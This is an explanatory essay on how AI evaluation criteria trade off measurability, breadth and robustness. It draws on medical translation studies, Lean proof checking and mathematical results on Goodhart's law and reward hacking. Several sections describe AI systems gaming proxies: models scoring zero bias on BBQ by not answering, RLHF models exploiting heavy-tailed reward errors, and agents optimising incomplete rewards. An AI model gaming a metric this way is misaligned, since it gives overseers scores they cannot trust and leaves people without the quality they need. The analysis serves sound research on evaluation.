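# Why "good" performance is hard to define for an AI system: criteria that are measurable, broad and robust

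## Turning a goal into a test: measurable, broad and robust criteria

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does something people want. People usually state this goal in a few ordinary words, such as "translate well" or "answer truthfully". Evaluators cannot score a system on a goal in this form, so they replace it with a criterion, a full rule for judging success that specifies the tasks, the conditions and the scoring method. Most of the trouble starts with this replacement, because a criterion that is easy to apply may leave out much of the goal, and a system may satisfy it in a way nobody wanted.

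Suppose a hospital wants to translate its discharge notes, the written instructions patients get on what was wrong, which medicines to take and when to call for help. In *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 200 discharge records from one hospital in New England. Of the 100 patients who preferred a language other than English, 8 received instructions in that language. Professional translation often takes several days, and by then the patient has left. A machine could translate the notes immediately if its translations were good enough.

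Most translation systems are now trained, which means that a computer adjusts a system's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs come closer to the desired ones. A system can memorise the examples it trained on, so evaluators score it on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. A metric is the procedure that turns the system's outputs into a number. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a metric, which lets different groups compare their systems.

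### From the goal to a number

Turning the goal "translate our notes well" into a number takes four steps: naming the ability, choosing tasks, choosing a scoring rule and combining the results. Part of the goal can be lost at each step. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) went through all four in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, a study at Seattle Children's Hospital that compared a commercial machine translation system with professional translators in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

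They defined good translation in terms of fluency, adequacy (accuracy, completeness and fit to the context), preservation of meaning, and severity of errors. The list leaves out whether a tired parent can follow the text, which is a defensible choice and at least a visible one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from a loose idea to a measuring instrument without first spelling out what the idea covers. When researchers skip that step, they haven't decided what to leave out.

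To make the test tasks, the Seattle team cut 34 real sets of instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. They used only the free-flowing text, and only notes from a children's hospital, so the results apply less directly to an elderly patient who takes a dozen medicines.

The team scored errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect) and counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. In one example of a 1, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning about a "test tube". In an example of a 2, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". These two errors count equally when the scores are reduced to impactful or not.

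Combining scores into one average can hide large differences between languages. Across all four languages, the machine averaged 3.53 for error severity and the professionals 4.48, but the machine nearly matched the professionals in Spanish (4.66 against 4.69) and did far worse in Somali (2.43 against 4.47). The error rate also depends on whether you count sections or complete instruction sets. Only 7% of the machine's Spanish sections contained a clinically impactful error, but 8 of the 34 complete Spanish instruction sets contained at least one, and patients take home the complete set.

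People then read the final score as a measure of the system's ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure (a "construct" is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose questions came from a popular tutorial site. The best-scoring models are the ones that had that site in their training data, so their scores are repeatable but measure memory rather than coding ability. Adding more questions from the same site would make the scores more precise but no more valid.

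### Three demands, and three ways to score the hospital's translations

Criteria can be more or less measurable, broad and robust. A criterion is measurable if evaluators can score it consistently and at acceptable cost. It is broad if it covers everything the goal includes, not just one convenient part. It is robust if it still reflects the goal when the inputs change, or when somebody selects or trains systems to score well on it.

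The cheapest option for the hospital is word overlap. A professional translates a batch of notes once to create the references, and a program counts how many words, and runs of words, a system's output shares with them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, scored six systems this way on two invented medical summaries, and warn that such metrics penalise a wrong dose and a change of style equally. For example, suppose the reference reads "take two tablets every morning with food". The output "take ten tablets every morning with food" shares six of its seven words, while "have two tablets with breakfast each day" shares only three, so the dangerous version scores higher. The Arabic references in the 2026 study began as drafts from AI tools, which a human translator then reviewed.

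A panel of translators would catch the ten tablets. In Seattle, two professional translators per language first practised together on six sets of instructions. Each then scored about half the sections without knowing which translations came from the machine, and pediatricians settled the cases whose clinical effect was unclear. In total, the translators evaluated sections 1,184 times, giving four scores each time. Martos and colleagues concede that the translators could still have recognised the machine's style. The translators also judged each translation beside the English original, whereas patients read it without the original. Some systems do pass this kind of test. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters found a language model's translations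 of 100 notes accurate.

The hospital presumably cares most about whether patients understand their treatment once they are home. Researchers can score this, with effort. In *Predictors for patients understanding reason for hospitalization*, Weerahandi, Ziaeian and colleagues (2018) used telephone interviews within a week of discharge to ask older patients why they had been in hospital. For heart failure, "weak heart" earned full credit, "trouble breathing" partial credit and "not feeling well" none. About 60% fully understood their diagnosis. But the study enrolled only 395 of the 3,743 older patients the medical service discharged in that period, and it took only speakers of English or Spanish, which would have excluded many of the people a translation system is for.

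| Criterion | Measurable | Broad | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference | Yes, almost free once references exist | No, it covers wording only | No, a wrong dose barely moves it and developers can train towards it |
| Ratings by a panel of translators | Partly, since trained people must read every text | Partly, it covers accuracy, style and danger but not the reader | Fairly, since raters check each text against the original |
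| Patients' later understanding | Poorly, it needs interviews and many patients | Yes, it comes closest to the goal | Partly, since staff and patients move it too |

### How the demands pull against each other

The conflict between measurability and breadth is most visible when the same translations go through both a narrow and a broad test. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, did this in London with a booklet on myeloma, a blood cancer. Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking volunteers were randomly given either a professional Bengali translation or one from Google Translate. Independent assessors who did not know which was which gave the professional version 73 out of 100, a pass, and the machine version 51, a fail. The machine version had 11 errors serious enough to change the meaning completely or make the text unusable,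 compared with 1 in the professional version. In one place, it turned a sentence about what the medicine does into an instruction for the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible.

Assessors easily told the two booklets apart, but readers' understanding showed no such difference. The main question was whether readers had grasped that the treatment prolongs life but does not cure. Of those who read the professional version, 15% had, compared with 16.4% of those who read the machine version. Translation quality may still matter, because the broad criterion was too blunt to separate the booklets with only 121 readers, most of whom failed whichever version they had. The estimate is compatible with anything from a third of the odds of understanding to three times the odds. A hospital that must choose a system this month will be tempted to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands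 in for the goal. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning products, calls this temptation the streetlight effect, after the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is there.

Measurability also conflicts with robustness. Word overlap is easy to score because the references and the rule stay fixed, but this also lets developers optimize for the rule. If the hospital promises its contract to the vendor with the highest overlap, vendors can imitate the habits of the translator who wrote the references. If the test notes leak into the training data, a system can reproduce the references. Either way, the scores rise without the doses becoming safer, an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law. New notes with new references every year would help, but the hospital would have to pay for another round of professional translation each time,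 and this year's scores would be harder to compare with last year's. An exact rule can be fragile even when nobody is optimizing for it. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, relabelling the options from (A) to (1) or adding a space before the answer could shift accuracy by about 5%.

Breadth and robustness conflict for a different reason. A broad criterion, such as how well patients understand their care, is also affected by many things other than the AI system being tested. Among the patients whom Weerahandi and colleagues studied, 71% of those under cardiology teams fully understood their diagnosis, against 43% of those under teams without trainee doctors. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, cites a study in which each additional medicine was associated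 with a 10–15% drop in patients' understanding of their medicines. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, understanding rose when doctors added a one-page summary and a spoken explanation, and had patients repeat the instructions back. If the hospital introduces a translation system in the same month as a routine like this, the interviews will show an improvement, but the translations may not have contributed to it.

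Random assignment, as in the London study, removes that confusion but requires a trial for every new system. Even then, selecting systems on patients' recall could favour omission unless the interview covers every warning, because a translation that drops half the warnings is shorter and probably easier to remember. The hospital could instead use a narrower criterion, such as whether every drug name and dose is correct. That criterion is consistent across wards and hard to meet by accident, but it doesn't cover the rest of the note.

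### A perfect bias score from models that did not answer

A system can meet a criterion while missing the goal, as Anthropic found with its own models. The company wanted to know whether they relied on social stereotypes, and chose the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine social dimensions. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means strong stereotyping, −1 means strong bias against the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Anthropic spent months comparing BBQ with similar tests, and an engineer needed a full week to implement it. Its developers had earlier spent about two person-years building it.

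Some of the models scored 0, and the team took this as progress. Then one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. They weren't, and Anthropic wrote that the results were "technically unbiased, but they were also completely useless".

A bias score of 0 on BBQ can result from fairness or from not answering, and the metric does not distinguish the two. Similarly, the hospital's system could avoid mistranslating doses by returning a blank page. Reporting the share of questions answered alongside the bias score exposes a system that answers nothing, but one that answers the easy questions and skips the delicate ones would need a finer check. The same account describes a related difficulty with harmlessness: a model can avoid harm by declining every request, and no formula determines how much helpfulness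 should offset that. The account gives no indication that anyone had trained the models to score well on BBQ.

### Proof checking, where the scoring is nearly exact

In mathematics, by contrast, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and a small trusted program then checks the steps. Checking takes little effort and is repeatable, and persuasive prose can't influence the result. For a benchmark of open conjectures, the research group Epoch AI therefore requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. It could instead have asked for concrete objects that a computer can test, such as a particular graph, but that excludes most open problems, and Epoch AI found that it still produces both false passes and false failures.

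Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, so the difficulty moves to whether that statement says what people meant. Software engineers have long known this problem. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes, a formal proof guarantees a program only relative to its specification. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is a closed and bounded one, such as an interval with its endpoints.) One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another is trivially true, because it holds whenever two of its points are taken to be the same. It has nothing to do with the theorem, but Lean would accept a correct proof of it. In a pilot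 on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements from a leading system differed in meaning from the originals.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the gap on 227 university-level statements. Their AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also passed two language models acting as judges of faithfulness. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review, mostly by AI, attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections of these newer models' work to translation errors. Most of their measured gap therefore comes from the judge, which now needs more correction than the models do.

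People make such mistakes as well. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of problems stated in Lean, have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. Some were mistranslated into Lean, and others were wrong because the original text was vague or did not say what its author intended. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a Lean users' forum, Nguyễn (2025) announced that an AI system had proved a problem of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the statement was correct. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how an early solution settled one reading of a vaguely worded problem when it was still unclear whether Erdős had meant it that way. An AI system later produced another formal proof, and mathematicians now regard the problem as solved.

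Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, checking the Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time consists of a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean establishes the theorem, but point out places where the two versions differ. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean check does not verify its argument. They also gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument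 in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the inequality but did not reveal the mistake in the user's version.

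## Mathematical results on optimising a proxy

A hospital that gives its translation contract to the vendor with the highest word overlap turns a useful number into a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the outcome. The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions leave open when this happens and how much damage to expect. Mathematicians and economists have since worked out a fair amount about the first question but much less about the second.

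### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post announcing the paper, *New paper* (2018), illustrates all four with a basketball team that wants skilled players but selects them by height.

Tall people tend to play basketball better, but selecting on height alone also selects for whatever makes height differ from skill. A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional mechanism. The extremal mechanism appears when selection reaches cases unlike those where the link was observed. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In the causal mechanism, somebody acts on the proxy,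 or hopes to, in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a person who notices that height and skill are correlated takes up basketball in order to grow. The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims, such as a player who lies about his height or a vendor who imitates the hospital's reference translator.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some merit, because in the regressional case the relationship between proxy and goal doesn't collapse. Height, for example, predicts skill exactly as well as it did before. Regressional and extremal failures also differ greatly in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it, whereas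 extremal failures involve a sharp change in behaviour, often with little or no warning.

### Selecting on a noisy score

A simple calculation illustrates the regressional case. Let V be a candidate's true value, X the error in its score, and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5.

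More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)). If the error had a variance of 4 instead of 1, a score of 3 would give an expected true value of only 0.6. Candidates' true values vary around the expected value, but with both variances at 1, only about one in 60 of those scoring 3 has a true value of 3 or more.

Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. The best scorer out of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 100 the figures are 3.5 and 1.8, and for the best of 10,000 they are 5.4 and 2.7. Because the true value keeps rising, an evaluator should still pick the top scorer, but should not take its score at face value. An evaluator who knows the two variances can correct the score. Otherwise, the evaluator can score the winner again on fresh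 material, where the errors will be new.

### When large errors are less rare

This reassuring result depends on the error's distribution. Normally distributed errors become rare extremely fast as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, which financial returns often have, extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the true values stay normal but the error has the density 2 / (π(1 + x²)²), which is heavy-tailed but still has mean 0 and variance 1.

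| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of about 3, an evaluator would see no sign of trouble. Above that, candidates with higher scores are worse on average. A score of 20 requires either a very large error or a very large true value, and with these distributions the error is far more likely. As the score rises, the expected true value therefore falls back towards 0, the expected value of a candidate picked at random.

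*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both halves of this comparison in general form, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then raising the required score without limit brings the expected true value back to its overall average. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

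The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how the tails of V and X compare. If V and X share one distribution, however heavy-tailed, the symmetry argument still attributes half of the score to each. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper shows that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds, from the same line of work, that optimising the proxy remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

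Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score outputs, and developers then train the language model to raise that score. A penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, keeps the language model close to the model it started from. Many developers hope this limits the harm from errors in the reward.

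If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an average reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the original model and being no more useful than it. Suppose the trained model almost always behaves like the original, but with probability c/t produces an output whose reward is at least t. This adds roughly c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence from the original is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the original model's probability of a reward above t. If q shrinks exponentially, as e^(−at), this bound stays at ac. If q has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the bound shrinks towards zero as t increases. This proves that such models exist but leaves open whether training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow.

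They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by examining the rewards for random strings and for 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by a few hundredths, with a large KL divergence. These results are decent evidence against catastrophic tails in those two models, but the tests covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and both models are small and several years old.

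Real systems most clearly break the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose true values are normally distributed, candidates with values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and the metric scores all other candidates exactly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, but nearly all very high scores come from the middle group, because a large error there is much more likely than a very high true value. As the required score rises, the expected true value approaches 1 instead of continuing to grow. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0, but candidates nearer 1 need a smaller error to reach the required score, so those selected are increasingly concentrated near 1. Kwa and colleagues also favour some dependence of this kind as the explanation for why true quality fell in other researchers' experiments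 with small reward models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the three cases without assuming independence.

Best-of-n selection is a milder form of optimisation. It draws n answers from the unmodified model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it can only choose among answers the model could already produce. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, with a cap on n, this method avoids the severe failure that KL-penalised training allows. The proof covers rewards with "sub-Weibull" tails, which can be heavier than exponential but must be thinner than the power-law tail used for the table above.

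Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works when the extreme values are errors, but a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

A proxy can also measure part of a goal perfectly and omit the rest. Economists studied this problem long before it became pressing in machine learning, using the relationship between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Likewise, factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the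 machines.

Their simplest model concerns a home contractor who divides his attention between something the client can measure, such as finishing on time, and something the client cannot, such as care over details. A job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he splits it, so for a fixed fee he will split it as the client wishes. If the client adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour of care still takes as much effort as an hour of hurrying but earns him nothing extra. He therefore moves all his attention to the deadline, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract has no bonus, even if the client can measure punctuality perfectly.

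The extreme conclusion comes from treating the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. If work on one makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable one is stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can do better by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another.

The advice to pay a fixed wage transfers poorly to AI because it relies on a worker who does a reasonable job without extra incentives, whereas reinforcement learning changes a system only through the reward. The nearest equivalent is to leave the system's existing behaviour alone and not train on the measurable part. The diagnosis behind the advice transfers better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which are usually incomplete because nobody can foresee every case or because writing them all down would be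 too expensive. Some contracts are deliberately incomplete because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more.

### When a proxy omits part of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when an optimiser works on an incomplete proxy indefinitely. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. A constraint links all the attributes, so past some point raising one means lowering another.

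Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1 for revenue and engagement and at 7 for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximise the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. One route takes it through 5 on every attribute, for a total of 20, the best possible. But the proxy can still rise, from 10 to about 14.1, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are both 0. The total is then also about 14.1, less than the initial 16.

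In this example the loss stops there, because pushing diversity below 0 would gain the system nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is much harsher: the true value eventually falls below any level you care to name. It needs correspondingly strong assumptions:

- The proxy stays fixed, and the system pushes it all the way to its limit.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
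- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Real systems often break the theorem's assumptions. Developers eventually stop training, and many attributes can only get so bad. For example, a translation can't omit more warnings than the original contains. A better translation model may also improve doses, warnings and tone at once, because greater underlying ability loosens the constraint. The constraint still binds when attributes compete for something fixed, such as the length of a one-page summary or the patience of its reader. In those cases, the theorem is a good guide to the direction of the damage, though not necessarily to its size.

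Limited optimisation can be safe in this model. If the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitably built proxy rises only when the true value does, but this requires the system to protect things that nobody listed. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy as they go. At each step they include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, let the system make a small change, and then reassess. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. If the system might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also concludes that a highly capable optimiser turns an under-specified proxy into a catastrophe, while a more limited one can still bring gains.

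### When no two policies can set the reward functions at odds

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that proxies that are incomplete but safe under any amount of optimisation are rare. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy in the set to another raises the expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can make the true reward worse.

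Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no switch among the eight possible combinations of rooms raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

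The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, on half of all days, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy averages 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second, but the true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the policy with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies with equal reward therefore lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different reward values are parallel. If the surfaces for two reward functions lie at different angles, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other.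 This remains true among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or among those that are almost free of randomness, because small changes in every direction are still available.

Over a finite set of policies there may be no such step. Skalse and colleagues claim in their second theorem that for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some other reward function is unhackable with it without being constant or equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition: the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. This rules out any set of only two policies. If two policies have unequal value, a second reward function can rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally,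 which makes it constant. The same paper extends the theory to systems that plan inside a learned model of the world, which can be wrong just as a reward can. It finds a similar impossibility result for these systems, but no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets.

The theorems assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The impossibility result also requires a set of policies with volume, meaning that the set contains some policy and every slight variation on it. A language model has far more possible inputs than adjustable parameters, so the policies it can represent don't fill out a volume. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example where an unhackable simplification exists and one where it doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a proxy is safe for a particular network, but it gives little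 reason to expect one to be safe by luck.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and a weaker guarantee is sometimes available. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only a baseline policy and the policy that is best under a proxy corrected with feedback. It proves, under its assumptions, that the latter is never worse than the baseline in true reward. That guarantee may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy a newly trained system.

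### Why these theorems give no rate of failure

A proxy is hackable if at least one bad switch exists, and the definition does not take into account how many there are. The eight cleaning plans form 28 pairs. The proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it puts exactly one pair in the wrong order. A proxy that rewarded the robot for leaving rooms dirty would also be hackable, with 22 pairs in the wrong order.

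Counting pairs wouldn't give a rate either, because training doesn't draw them at random. A robot that starts by doing nothing and learns to clean the attic improves on both measures, but one that starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and learns to clean the attic instead moves between two policies that the measures rank in opposite order. Some reversals hardly matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it does no harm that the dishwashing reward would rank that policy low. They suggest weighting each reversal by the chance that it occurs during training, which requires knowing how training behaves.

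The results on tails have the same gap. They describe the limit as the required score grows, but don't specify the score at which the decline begins. In the table, the decline begins near 3. If the heavy-tailed error affected only one candidate in a million, it would begin at a higher score, perhaps higher than any real selection process reaches.

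## Mathematical results on combining many tasks in one score

Evaluators can repair a proxy that omits part of the goal by adding tasks or metrics for the missing parts. To rank systems, they must then combine each system's results into one number, called an aggregate score. This requires weighting the tasks, explicitly or implicitly. If system A is ahead on one task and system B on another, evaluators can put either system first by giving enough weight to the task it does better on. The order of two systems is independent of the weights only if one is at least as good as the other on every task.

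### Testing an agent in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took breadth about as far as it can go. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards in return. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

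- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Chess is in it, and so is a game of guessing coin tosses.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

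Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. The weights cannot all be equal, because E is infinite and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. They point out that intelligence tests already reward using this principle. For example, people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

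The weights strongly affect the score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and is fairly complex. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher.

Nobody can compute these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest would require ruling out all shorter programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. A computation can still approach the true value in the limit. Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test on that basis in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

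The choice of reference machine is a more serious obstacle to neutral weights, because it can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter are not worried by this choice, since switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But a task's weight is 2^−K, so a change of only 2 bits in K changes the weight by a factor of four. Suppose agent X earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent Y earns 0.3 and 0.8. On a machine that describes the maze in 3 bits and the card game in 5, X leads by 0.12 to 0.06. If another machine needs 5 bits for the maze and 3 for the card game, Y leads by 0.11 to 0.05.

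*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment that gives no reward after that action and full reward after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other environments in their old proportions, which amounts to adding about ten bits to each of their programs. If the measure uses that machine while AIXI keeps its original one, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings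 its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

They agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short program that translates to and from a standard machine limits the problem, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

### Averaging over Atari games

A finite set of tasks can be weighted equally, but only if the scores share a common unit. Reinforcement learning researchers often test agents on dozens of old Atari games whose raw points aren't comparable. They rescale each game to give random play a score of 0 and an average human a score of 1. This rescaling also determines how much each game counts in the combined score. In a game where people barely beat random play, the unit is tiny and a good agent can score 10 or 50.

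Here are two agents on three games, with invented scores.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A's mean score is almost four times the human level, although A is well below human level in two of the three games. B has the higher median. The median can also hide a failure, since B's score in Game 1 could drop to 0 and its median would still be 1.0.

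In real results, too, one task can greatly raise the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond, where human level is 1. In a suite of 55 games, that one score adds at least 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level.

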